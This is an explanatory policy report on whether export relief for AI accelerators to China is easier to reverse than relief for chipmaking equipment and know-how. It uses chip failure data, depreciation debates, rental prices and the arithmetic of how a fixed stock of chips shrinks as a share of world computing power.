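# How quickly imported AI chips lose strategic value compared with chipmaking equipment and know-how

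## What is being compared, and what does it mean to take export relief back?

Export controls are rules that require a company to obtain a government licence before it sells certain goods, software or services abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's supply of the chips that train and run large AI models, and its ability to make them. Export relief is permission to sell items that the controls would otherwise block. A government can grant relief as its part of a bargain and withdraw it later, but the buyer keeps whatever has already arrived. The value of what the buyer keeps depends heavily on whether it received finished chips, chipmaking machines or chipmaking know-how.

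### Chips, chip factories and skill

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes chips as generally smaller than a postage stamp, with billions of components that store, move and process data. An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 and H200 or Huawei's Ascend. It mostly multiplies large grids of numbers, which it can do only as fast as data reaches it. To run at full speed, it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that manufacturers package beside it.

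Accelerators differ in speed, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's rated computing speed as a number of H100s. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, so it counts as one. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) puts the H200's processing power about 32% above that of Huawei's 910C, which makes a 910C worth roughly three quarters of an H100. The unit is crude because it ignores memory. An H200 has more and faster memory than an H100, which matters a good deal when running a trained model for users.

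A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. Machines lay down a film, coat it with a light-sensitive layer, print a pattern on that layer with light, etch away the material that the pattern leaves exposed, then inspect and measure the result. The fab repeats this cycle for many layers over months. The wafer is then cut into chips, which are tested and packaged. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A node is a generation of manufacturing process, named in nanometres, such as 7 nm or 5 nm. A smaller number means more densely packed circuits.

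Export controls constrain China most in lithography, the printing step. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints with 13.5-nanometre light. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (June 2026), an EUV machine makes that light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second, contains over 100,000 parts and costs $150 million to $400 million. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines, and none has gone to China for production. The best lithography that China can import is deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography, which prints with 193-nanometre light through a layer of water. Chinese fabs print finer features with these older machines by multi-patterning, which means exposing one layer several times. The method works, but *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington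 think tank CNAS, notes that it cuts yields sharply and makes production slower and more expensive.

An accelerator only does computing, while a lithography machine lets its owner make more accelerators every year. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, estimated in *Wafer Wars*, its commentary on the US rules of October 2023, that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, had 7 nm capacity of close to 20,000 wafers a month, enough for millions of accelerators even at a 50% yield. A wafer holds about 60 chips the size of an H100, so 240,000 wafers a year at that yield would give roughly seven million. Actual output would be lower because phone processors compete for the same wafers, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that some experts regard HBM as a key bottleneck for Huawei's chips. Even so, the estimate shows how many accelerators one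 purchase of machines could make possible.

Know-how covers the recipes, documents and practised skill that a fab needs to make working chips at an acceptable cost. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. It can also be specific to one company. In Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson explains that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could not simply take over the fabs of its American rival Intel, because the two companies lay out transistors differently, tune their chemicals to their own processes and fit their equipment to specific production lines. At best, TSMC could rebuild the fabs around the existing machines.

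Toolmakers tend to pass on know-how when they sell equipment. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a think-tank study based on company accounts and industry interviews, describes how the large toolmakers train customers to get the most out of their machines. Until October 2022 they could also help Chinese customers plan, install, repair and troubleshoot advanced production lines, and industry sources told CSIS that this help sometimes included contract research on the manufacturing process. A bargain that allowed equipment sales but no transfer of know-how would have to restrict some of this ordinary service work.

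### The US controls since October 2022

Until 2022 Washington had mostly aimed to stay a generation or two ahead of China; that year it began seeking the largest lead possible. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, began requiring licences for advanced chips, the computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment. It also required a licence for "US persons", broadly American citizens, residents and companies, who support the development or production of certain chips in China. The law firm Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) notes that this requirement covers even work on items from outside the United States that are not otherwise subject to the export rules. For equipment, IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export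 Controls* lists restrictions by item, buyer and intended use, plus the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to foreign machines that depend on American technology. According to the Congressional Research Service, Washington tightened the chip thresholds in October 2023, after Nvidia had designed models for China that fell just under the first ones, and added controls on HBM and more tools in December 2024. It has since both loosened and tightened its chip policy. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way to licensed sales of the H200, but by November Nvidia had stopped its licensed shipments, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports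 that the Commerce Department that same month tightened sales to third-party data centres abroad and required new licences for five countries where it saw a risk of diversion.

### Reversal and residual advantage

Suppose the United States and China agreed to develop advanced AI together, and China joined partly for easier access to American technology. Before signing, the United States would want to know what China would keep if it later broke the agreement. The answer also affects China's incentive to stay. China would have much less to lose by leaving if it had received a complete manufacturing process in the first year than if its benefits came in yearly instalments that stopped when it left.

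Reversal means stopping sales again after a period of relief. It ends the flow of new deliveries but leaves the buyer's existing stock in place. US practice is similar even where American officials have more reach than they do inside China. In May 2026, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that companies headquartered in China need licences for advanced chips. But "until further notice", the guidance does not itself require bona fide data-centre operators to stop using or servicing chips (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2026).

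Residual advantage is what the buyer still has at a given time after reversal that it would not have had without the relief. As a formula:

R(t) = W(t) − N(t)

Here W(t) is what the buyer holds at time t after relief and reversal, and N(t) is what it would have held at the same time if no relief had ever come. Take a buyer that receives 100,000 accelerators over a year, each worth one H100-equivalent, after which sales stop. Assume that its other sources would have given it 200,000 H100-equivalents by the end of that year and a million three years later, and that a tenth of the imported chips fail in the meantime. (All these numbers are invented.)

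| H100-equivalents | When sales stop | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Without relief, N | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| With relief and reversal, W | 300,000 | 1,090,000 |
| Residual advantage, R | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| R as a share of N | 50% | 9% |

Almost all the imported chips still work, but they now equal less than a tenth of the buyer's other computing power, down from half. If the buyer had instead received chipmaking machines that add 50,000 chips a year, the residual advantage would have started near zero and grown to 150,000 chips after three years of production, with all of that growth coming after sales had stopped.

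The example assumes that the imports come on top of everything else, but they might replace some domestic orders. If the buyer ordered 40,000 fewer domestic H100-equivalents because better foreign chips were available, the residual advantage on the day sales stop would be 60,000. It could fall further if the domestic chipmaker, short of orders, then built less capacity. A buyer that foresees the reversal, however, has an incentive to order early and in bulk. CSIS found plenty of this behaviour. Huawei stockpiled enough American chips to meet several years of demand before Washington closed the gaps in its rules, and in July 2024 the heads of ASML and another Dutch toolmaker, ASM, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb all the equipment they had bought. One year of relief can therefore deliver more than one year's normal purchases.

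N(t) is the hardest term to estimate because nobody can observe it. Even China's actual production is uncertain. Phillips-Robins and Tan cite two estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei could make in 2025: 200,000 from the Trump administration and about 800,000 from SemiAnalysis. Before any adjustment for chip speed, 100,000 imported chips equal six months of Huawei's output at the lower estimate and about six weeks at the higher one. The American Enterprise Institute describes Huawei's current production as a fraction of what the US-led industry makes, which is no doubt right but does not show which estimate is closer.

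For equipment, the baseline depends on the machine. China already buys DUV immersion tools in quantity, because only the most advanced ones are banned for the whole country. CNAS reports that 70% of the immersion systems ASML sold in 2024 went to Chinese entities. Relief on those tools would mainly help the specific companies that cannot now buy them legally. China has also reportedly built an EUV prototype, but CNAS does not expect it to be commercially viable before 2030, so an imported EUV machine would give China something it would otherwise lack for years. China's own toolmakers also remain small. CSIS estimates that they supplied 9.6% of the equipment bought in China in 2023, while another analyst estimates 15%.

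### Three kinds of lifetime

How long a chip lasts can mean several things. Physical life is how long an item works. Economic life is how long it is worth running, given the cost of electricity, space and upkeep and what a newer machine could do with the same power supply. Strategic life is how long it affects the balance between rivals.

An operator may retire a working accelerator because a newer one would make better use of its place in the data centre, but only if the operator can get the newer one. A buyer cut off from new imports has more reason to keep old chips running, so taking export relief back can itself lengthen the economic life of the chips already delivered. Book value is a poor guide to how long that life will be. Thompson's Stratechery essay mentions TSMC fabs that are fully written off but still make chips for cars, stereos and refrigerators at low cost.

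An asset's strategic life depends on what everyone else has. Phillips-Robins and Tan define a country's computing power as its stock of AI processors, weighted by how effective each one is, and put the American advantage over China at roughly ten to one. A fixed batch of chips can keep doing useful work for years while its share of these totals shrinks. A chip's strategic value can also outlast the chip itself, if it helped to train a model that its owner still uses after the chip burns out. Know-how lasts as long as people remember it, practise it and pass it on, and its strategic life depends on whether the process it supports still makes chips that matter.

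The comparison also depends on when the balance between rivals matters most. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* argues that the case for the controls depends on whether AI transforms the economy within two or three years or takes a decade or more. The same question affects how reversible export relief is. If the decisive period is close, accelerators delivered today will be near full strength throughout it, while a new production line may spend much of it being installed and tuned. Over ten years, the production line is likely to become the more valuable of the two.

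### The claim under test

A common claim is that export relief is far easier to take back if it covers only finished chips than if it covers equipment or process technology. The reasoning is that chips age and better ones replace them, so the buyer has to keep coming back to the seller, whereas chipmaking machines keep producing and the people who run them learn to manage without the seller. Thompson has favoured a policy along these lines, and the Sharp Tech podcast episode *AI Promises and Chip Precariousness* (2025) discusses lifting the chip ban while tightening controls on chipmaking equipment. But Thompson's main concern was that China would have less reason to leave Taiwan alone if it did not need TSMC's chips.

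The claim is that chips age faster than machines and skills, so it can hold even if chips age slowly, as long as machines and skills age even more slowly. It fails if the difference in ageing rates is small, which could happen in three ways.

Chips may stay valuable for longer than the claim assumes. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation has overtaken the H200, but Phillips-Robins and Tan note that many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still used H200s in April 2026. They warn that chips last several years, so the effects of a mistaken export decision persist well after officials correct it.

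Using chips may also create lasting products. A trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy at almost no cost and run on other hardware. Phillips-Robins and Tan say that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that reached China before the tighter rules of 2023. A later export ban could not remove those models or what DeepSeek's engineers learned from building them.

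Finally, machines or skills may decay faster than the claim assumes. Lithography tools need regular maintenance from their maker, and CNAS argues that cutting it off would significantly degrade China's fleet of immersion machines within a year, whereas continued servicing might keep them running for as long as 30 years. The one-year estimate comes from advocates of a service ban, who cite a single unnamed expert for the claim that the tools need ASML's maintenance about every six months. If that estimate is even roughly right, a seller of machines can degrade what it has already delivered by withholding service, which a seller of chips can't do. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported in October that a bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would use this leverage by barring ASML from servicing machines in China as well as selling them.

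## How long do AI accelerators keep working, and how long are they worth running?

An accelerator needs far less servicing from its maker than a lithography machine does, so a buyer can keep using it after sales stop, until it fails or is no longer worth the electricity it uses. Accelerators fail less often than much of the commentary on AI chips suggests. It is harder to say when a working chip will stop being worth running, because that depends on what else the owner could buy and how much people will pay for computing.

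### Interruptions and dead chips

The most quoted reliability figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes how Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs (graphics processing units). Training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in one 54-day stretch. Meta attributed 148 of those stops to faulty GPUs and 72 to the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) packaged with them. Software bugs caused another 54, and network switches and cables caused 35.

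TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a calculation that at Meta's failure rate, about 9% of chips would fail each year, or 27% over three years. Adding 148 and 72 gives 220 stops, which is 1.3% of the chips in 54 days, or 9.1% over a full year. But this calculation assumes that every stop meant a chip had permanently failed.

When thousands of chips train one model, they work in lockstep, so a single error can halt them all. The operator therefore saves the model's state at intervals and restarts from the last save. A reset clears many of the errors and returns the chip to use. Over the 54 days, Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times and spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. It did not report how many chips it replaced, but the number could well be higher than three, since software can drop a faulty server from the run and leave the repair for later.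 If all 148 faulty GPUs had been beyond repair, the annual loss would have been 6.1%, a reasonable upper limit for this category.

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* estimates that an H100 fails about once in 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years. This figure also isn't a lifespan. It matches the total chip-hours in Meta's run divided by the run's 419 stops, so it includes failures caused by software bugs and bad cables.

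Better evidence on replacements comes from Delta, a machine at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. It has 448 A100s, the generation before the H100, and 608 H100s. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports 14,821 critical errors on the A100s in 895 days. In that time the operators replaced four A100s, all because they would not start up. The H100s had 1,821 errors in 146 days, and the operators replaced two, both for memory faults. At those rates, the operators would replace about 0.4% of the A100s and 0.8% of the H100s a year.

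An error can interrupt work without destroying the chip. In one incident on Delta, a memory fault on an H100 crashed a user's job, and the server was out of action for 19 hours while the operators cleared it of work and reset it. The reset swapped the faulty row of memory for a spare one, and the chip remained usable.

Six replacements are too few to estimate the rates precisely. On standard statistical assumptions, two lost H100s are consistent with a loss rate anywhere from roughly 0.1% to 3% a year. Delta's chips were also used less heavily than Meta's, with average utilisation of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s. The counts begin only after the machine had opened to users. Cui and colleagues' *Story of Two GPUs*, in the version published in November 2025, reports that errors were about ten times as frequent during the earlier test phase, when the centre also replaced hardware.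 After that phase, the A100s' error rate showed no clear trend with age over two and a half years.

Memory is the part most likely to limit the life of newer chips. The H100s on Delta had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often per chip as the A100s, which Cui and colleagues attribute mainly to the H100's larger memory (96 gigabytes, against 40 for the A100). Both chips have 512 spare rows for repairs. Eight repairs failed on the H100s in 146 days, while none failed on the A100s over a much longer period. The H200 has even more memory, so its losses could rise with age in a way not seen in the A100 record.

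### Fleets that ran for years

Oak Ridge National Laboratory operated a much larger fleet for longer. Its Summit supercomputer had 27,756 V100s, the generation before the A100. In *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, Oles, Schmedding and colleagues (2024) searched Summit's logs from January 2020 to May 2022 for double-bit errors, memory faults that a chip can detect but not correct. Only 112 chips had any, and the laboratory removed 11 of the 33 that had more than one. The monthly number of errors stayed roughly constant, although chips that had worked harder over their lives were more prone to them.

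Oles and colleagues studied memory faults, so their count is not the total number of chips that failed. Summit's V100 chips also had a light workload. Their lifetime average power draw clustered around 21, 49 and 76 watts, while a V100 draws more than 100 watts even on undemanding work. Accelerators that train AI models around the clock are under more strain.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory had planned to run its Summit supercomputer for five years. It kept the machine going through 2024 because scientists still wanted the computing time and the data centre still had room, according to *Summit's bonus year of scientific achievement* (2024), published by the laboratory's computing facility, OLCF. OLCF says such machines are usually retired because they become obsolete and needs change. Data Center Dynamics' *Oak Ridge National Laboratory to retire Summit supercomputer in November 2024* notes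 that Summit was still the ninth most powerful supercomputer in the world when the laboratory announced its closure, after almost six years of service.

Titan, Summit's predecessor at Oak Ridge, is the main evidence that not every fleet ages this well. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* covers more than 100,000 GPU-years on a machine with 18,688 GPUs. The laboratory had to rework the machine three times, twice for the mechanical assembly and once for the circuit boards, and reliability depended on how well each GPU was cooled. A buyer cut off by export controls would find repairs on that scale much harder to organise than an owner on good terms with the manufacturer, and could lose a large part of a shipment to a design fault of this kind.

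Cloud companies have also kept old chips in service for years. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an anonymous compilation of reliability data, records that Microsoft's Azure ran Nvidia's K80 from 2014 to 2023 and the P100 from 2016 to 2023. Those ranges start in the year Nvidia launched each chip, so individual units probably served for less time than that. The V100s on Summit ran from 2018 to 2024, and IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU prices*, a commercial guide, was still tracking asking prices for second-hand V100s in the third quarter of 2026.

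This evidence conflicts with the widely repeated claim that data-centre GPUs last one to three years. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* took the claim from a social media post quoting an unnamed Google architect, whose identity the outlet could not verify. After looking into the post's origins, the software engineer Sean Goedecke concluded in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that the quotation probably came from a service that pays industry insiders for interviews and so rewards confident answers. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old TPUs, its own accelerators, at full utilisation. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. As Goedecke concedes, executives have reasons to make their hardware look good, but unlike the architect, they spoke under their own names.

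If a buyer loses its supplier and can't replace dead chips, the failure rate determines how fast its fleet shrinks. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate* addresses a similar problem for computing in orbit, where failed chips stay out of service. It estimates permanent losses at 2.5% to 6% a year, with 4% as the central figure. The estimate is loose, partly because it draws on Cui and colleagues' advice to keep 5% more chips than a job needs. That margin covers downtime and has little to do with how many chips die. The table applies the different rates to a fleet, assuming each rate stays constant.

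| Basis for the rate | Lost per year | Working after three years | Working after six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacements of A100s on Delta | 0.4% | 99% | 98% |
| Replacements of H100s on Delta | 0.8% | 98% | 95% |
| Central estimate for chips that nobody can replace | 4% | 88% | 78% |
| Every "faulty GPU" stop at Meta counted as a dead chip | 6.1% | 83% | 69% |
| GPU and memory stops at Meta counted as dead chips | 9.1% | 75% | 56% |

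Even with the misread figure, three-quarters of the chips would still work after three years. The earlier worked example assumed losses of about 3.5% a year, so that a tenth of the imported chips failed over the same period. That rate is cautious compared with Delta's record and close to the central estimate for chips that nobody can replace. The six-year column is less reliable because neither Meta's nor Delta's data cover H100s that old.

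### When a working chip is not worth its power

Data centres have a fixed supply of power, so the gain from replacing a working chip depends on how much more work a newer one does per kilowatt. Goedecke cites a comparison in which Nvidia's B100 draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work, making it 2.5 times as efficient.

Two separate tests apply to an old chip. Its owner should switch it off if its output is worth less than its running costs, and replace it if the extra output from new chips on the same power is worth more than the new chips cost. In symbols, let p be the price of a unit of computing, e the units that a chip produces per kilowatt-hour, c the running cost per kilowatt-hour, and k the purchase cost of the new chips, spread over their working life and expressed per kilowatt-hour:

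Switch off if p × e(old) < c

Replace if p × (e(new) − e(old)) > k

Running costs drop out of the second test because the owner pays them either way. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 kilowatts, and running costs are 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. It can hold 1,000 old chips that each produce one unit of computing an hour, or 500 new ones that each produce five. The new chips cost $700 an hour between them. (These figures are invented, apart from the ratio between the chips.)

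| Price of a unit of computing | $1.00 | $0.40 | $0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old chips' hourly income after running costs | $800 | $200 | −$50 |
| Extra hourly income from new chips, before buying them | $1,500 | $600 | $225 |
| Best choice if new chips are for sale | Replace | Keep | Switch off |
| Best choice if they are not | Keep | Keep | Switch off |

When computing is expensive, an owner who can buy new chips replaces the old ones even though they are still earning well. At a middling price, the old chips earn less but the owner keeps them, because the extra output from new chips would no longer cover their cost. An owner who cannot buy new chips only has to decide whether the old ones are worth running, and in this example they are until the price of computing falls below 20 cents. A high price can therefore lead owners in a well-supplied country to retire chips early, while owners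 in a country under export controls keep running theirs.

The efficiency gap depends on which chips and what kind of work are being compared. Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs the technology policy clinic at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), has cited a four- to fivefold gain for Nvidia's GB200 over the H100 in the speed of inference (running a trained model for users). He has also cited an index that puts the Blackwell generation at about 25 times as efficient. A 25-fold gain on its own workload would give an owner a strong reason to replace its H100s, but it might wait if the gain were 2.5-fold.

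### The accounting dispute

Companies depreciate the chips they buy, which means they deduct the price from profit gradually over the years they expect to use them. A $30,000 chip adds $5,000 a year in expenses on a six-year schedule and $10,000 a year on a three-year one. The total is the same, but the longer schedule raises reported profit in the early years.

According to *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, Microsoft, Google and Oracle lengthened their depreciation schedules from four years to six, and Meta lengthened its schedule from four years to five and a half. Amazon shortened its schedule from six years to five in February 2025, which reduced its operating income by $700 million. The investor Michael Burry argues that two to three years would be realistic. If he is right, the large cloud companies have been overstating their profits.

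*Lifespan of AI Chips*, published by Kshirsagar in October 2025, made the academic version of the argument and put useful life at one to three years. It used the example of Microsoft, which was spending about $80 billion a year on AI infrastructure. If half of that buys computing hardware that lasts three years, replacing it costs about $13 billion a year, about twice the annual charge under a six-year schedule. Kshirsagar worried that the low costs reported under the longer schedule could help large firms undercut newcomers while customers were choosing their suppliers. The essay relied on the unnamed Google architect for its claims about physical wear, but its argument from obsolescence is much stronger and doesn't depend on that source.

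Nvidia replied that older chips no longer suited to training the largest models can still run models for users or do general scientific computing. SiliconANGLE's trade-press article *Resetting GPU depreciation* similarly treats six years as the emerging standard and estimates that passing chips down to less demanding work extends their lives two to three times.

Kshirsagar answered Nvidia's argument in December 2025, in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. The argument would hold only if there were enough buyers for old chips, new supply arrived slowly enough for them to absorb each generation, and rental prices were healthy. Kshirsagar doubted all three. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-centre products a year and releasing a new generation every 12 to 18 months. The firms with the power and cooling to run second-hand chips were largely the same firms that would be selling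 them. But Kshirsagar accepted that old chips would sell at some price.

That concession matters more for export controls than the rest of the dispute. Burry and Kshirsagar ask whether a chip will earn back its purchase price, whereas a government that has stopped chip sales wants to know how much computing the buyer can still do. China's imported chips could still be useful after two years even if a two-year depreciation schedule were correct.

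### What the rental market adds

Many users rent accelerators by the hour, so rental prices track what older chips are still worth. Up to the end of 2025, these prices seemed to support the pessimistic view that accelerators lose value quickly. According to Princeton CITP, the H100 had fallen from a peak of more than $8 an hour to around $2.50. The data firm Silicon Data put the H100 at $2.10 and the A100 at $1.35 on 17 December 2025.

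Kshirsagar read the narrow gap between H100 and A100 rents as evidence that both had fallen to running costs plus a small margin. That conclusion seems too strong. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Doubling that to allow for the rest of the server and for cooling, and assuming electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, gives 14 cents an hour, a fifteenth of the December rent. Space, staff, networking and idle hours add to the cost, but they would have to be very expensive to account for the rest of the rent. The A100 has roughly a third of the H100's rated speed but rented for nearly two-thirds of the price, which could equally mean that many customers had work for which an older chip was good enough.

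Rents then rose through 2026 for the H100, the H200 and even the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020. CoreWeave, a cloud company, has an A100 contract that runs into 2029. Nvidia stopped making the A100 in 2024, so in 2029 the youngest of those chips will be about five years old and the oldest could be nine. A customer that signs such a contract expects the chips to work and be worth using well beyond the two or three years that Burry allows.

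This happened because demand for computing grew faster than the supply of new chips, and customers who could not get enough Blackwell chips bid for older ones. Kshirsagar had assumed that new supply would swamp the market for old chips. That did not happen in 2026, but it still could if chip production catches up with demand. Rents for the A100 and H100 may then fall as quickly as they did between the peak and 2025, and owners with access to newer hardware will have less reason to keep those chips.

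The size of these movements is uncertain because the price indices disagree. The two H100 figures in Kshirsagar's December essay, $2.50 and $2.10, differ by 16%. Some indices track advertised hourly prices, while others track signed contracts, which may run for years and carry large discounts. A change of that size between two dates means little unless both prices come from the same index. Second-hand prices are even less clear, because many are asking prices and a resale may void the warranty.

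The rents matter for export policy because they show that old accelerators remain useful. A customer with a choice of suppliers was willing to pay $1.35 an hour for a five-year-old design at what looked like the bottom of the market. A Chinese company that could not buy anything better might value the same chip more highly, so the world rent is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what the chip is worth to that company.

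Rents can't measure the balance of computing power between countries, because a shortage raises the value of everyone's chips. Suppose a country owns 1% of the world's computing power and adds none while rents double and the world total triples. Its chips now earn twice as much per hour, but its share has fallen to a third of 1%. An American official who looked only at rents would conclude that the chips had become more of a threat, even though the country's rivals had gained far more computing power. Rents also don't indicate how chips are used, since an A100 rented at the same price might be answering customer-service questions or helping a military laboratory.

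## How fast does a fixed stock of accelerators fall behind?

Even if no chip fails, a fixed batch of accelerators makes up a smaller share of the world's computing power every year because other buyers keep adding more. This dilution happens much faster than wear. It doesn't make the chips useless, though, and a batch that is negligible beside the world's total can remain a large part of its owner's computing power.

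### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose a country has C units of computing power and the world has W, so the country's share is C / W. The country adds nothing, while the world's stock grows by a factor g each year. The stock is W × g after one year, W × g² after two and W × g^t after t years. Dividing C by that total gives

share(t) = share(0) / g^t

where share(0) is the share at the start. The share halves every log 2 / log g years, however large it was to begin with.

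| Yearly growth factor of the world's stock, g | Time for a share to halve | Left after one year | Left after two years | Left after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 21 months | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| 2 | 12 months | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 2.5 | 9 months | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 3 | 8 months | 33% | 11% | 4% |

Chip failures make little difference to these numbers. If a fraction f of the batch fails each year, the formula becomes share(0) × ((1 − f) / g)^t. The central estimate for chips that nobody can replace is a loss of 4% a year. At that rate, with g at 2.5, the batch keeps 5.7% of its original share after three years, compared with 6.4% without failures.

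Stockpiling delays the decline but doesn't slow it. At g = 2.5, a buyer that stockpiles ten times as many chips falls to any given share about two and a half years later.

### How fast the world's stock is growing

The research group Epoch AI estimates the world's AI chip sales from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. It estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This is the growth rate of new capacity, which is easy to confuse with growth in the total stock, meaning everything sold so far. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock roughly tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents.

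The stock grew faster than sales because it was still small compared with what companies were buying. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock's growth will slow to that rate. A stock that tripled to 20 million in 2025 must have gained about 13 million that year. The table starts from these figures and assumes that sales grow 2.5-fold each year and that nobody retires chips.

| Year | Added in the year (H100-equivalents) | Stock at year's end | Growth factor of the stock | Share left to a batch held since the end of 2025 |
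|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 million | 20 million | 3.0 | 100% |
| 2026 | 33 million | 53 million | 2.7 | 38% |
| 2027 | 83 million | 137 million | 2.6 | 15% |
| 2028 | 208 million | 345 million | 2.5 | 6% |

A constant g of 2.5 is therefore a good approximation, though it slightly understates the dilution. Ignoring retirements also makes little difference. Even if owners had scrapped every chip sold in 2022 and 2023, the total of 20 million would fall by only about 8%, based on the quarterly figures in Epoch AI's *AI chip production*.

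The bigger uncertainty is whether sales can keep growing this fast. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the stock to grow about threefold again that year, but noted that spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output, with no guarantee of rapid growth afterwards. Growth has shown some signs of slowing since 2024, though Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant and thinks they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. If sales stayed at 13 million a year, a fixed batch's share would halve in 18 months instead of nine. The batch would keep 60% of its original share after one year, 43% after two and 33% after three.

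The Nvidia chips that China bought after the export controls of October 2022 have already shrunk to a small share of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips, until Washington banned those too a year later. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, together equivalent to 155,000 H100s. Based on Epoch AI's quarterly figures, that was about a tenth of all the AI computing power sold worldwide in 2022 and 2023. The true share was a little lower, because the figures leave out AMD's and Amazon's chips before 2024. By the end of 2025, the same chips made up 0.8% of the world's stock, even if all of them still worked.

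The record for computing power in a single data centre has grown even faster than the total, doubling every seven months since August 2024 (about 3.3-fold a year), according to Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That would have matched the world record in August 2024, but in November 2026 it was 7% of the size of the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

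### How long chips stay in frontier training

Dilution measures obsolescence by quantity. Another measure is how long developers keep using a chip design to train their largest models. Epoch AI calls this the design's frontier lifespan and measures it from the chip's release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. A model counts as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when its developer published it.

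Epoch AI matched its database of notable AI models to its database of AI hardware, leaving out gaming cards, and found 149 frontier models trained on 14 chip designs. It then dropped any design used to train a frontier model in the previous seven months, since developers might use it again. It chose seven months because, on modern designs, 95% of the gaps between one frontier model and the next were shorter than that.

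Five of the remaining designs were Nvidia's V100 or newer chips. Their median frontier lifespan was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. For seven older designs, the median was 2.6 years. Epoch AI gives more weight to the newer group because developers trained an average of 9.3 frontier models on each of those designs, compared with 2.1 on each older one. When it repeated the exercise with all notable models, large and small, the median for nine modern designs was only 2.1 years, because the nine included unpopular chips that developers soon abandoned.

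Five designs are a small sample. Developers often publish a model weeks or months after training it, so the true lifespans are somewhat shorter than measured. But leaving out designs still in use may exclude some of the longest-lived ones, which would bias the estimate downward.

For export policy, a more serious limitation is that the study tracks chip designs, while a government needs to know how quickly a fixed batch of chips falls behind. Nvidia sold the H100 and H200 generation for more than three years, according to Epoch AI's notes on chip sales, so a developer could keep enlarging a cluster without changing the type of chip. The Colossus 1 data centre, for example, grew from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents in under six months. A buyer whose supplier has stopped selling can't add more chips, so its batch will probably drop out of the world's ten largest training runs well before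 the design does.

The median of 3.9 years in frontier training also counts from when Nvidia releases a chip, not when a customer receives it. Nvidia began selling the H200 in 2024. If it lasts the median time, it will leave frontier training around 2028, about two years after the first licensed deliveries could have reached China. A Chinese company that could not buy anything newer might train its best models on H200s for much longer, whether or not those models rank among the world's ten largest.

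### Older chips lose more ground when they run agents

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* bases its H100-equivalents on 8-bit operations per second, which leaves out memory and the links between chips. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, depend heavily on both, so Epoch AI built an index of how well different hardware runs them. By that index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

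A fixed batch of average chips would have kept 38% of its share of rated computing power over that year, but only 22% of its share of the capacity to run agents. The gap arises because the average unit of rated computing power became about 1.8 times as good at running agents. Counting only H100-equivalents therefore overrates old chips for running agents, which is becoming a large part of companies' AI use.

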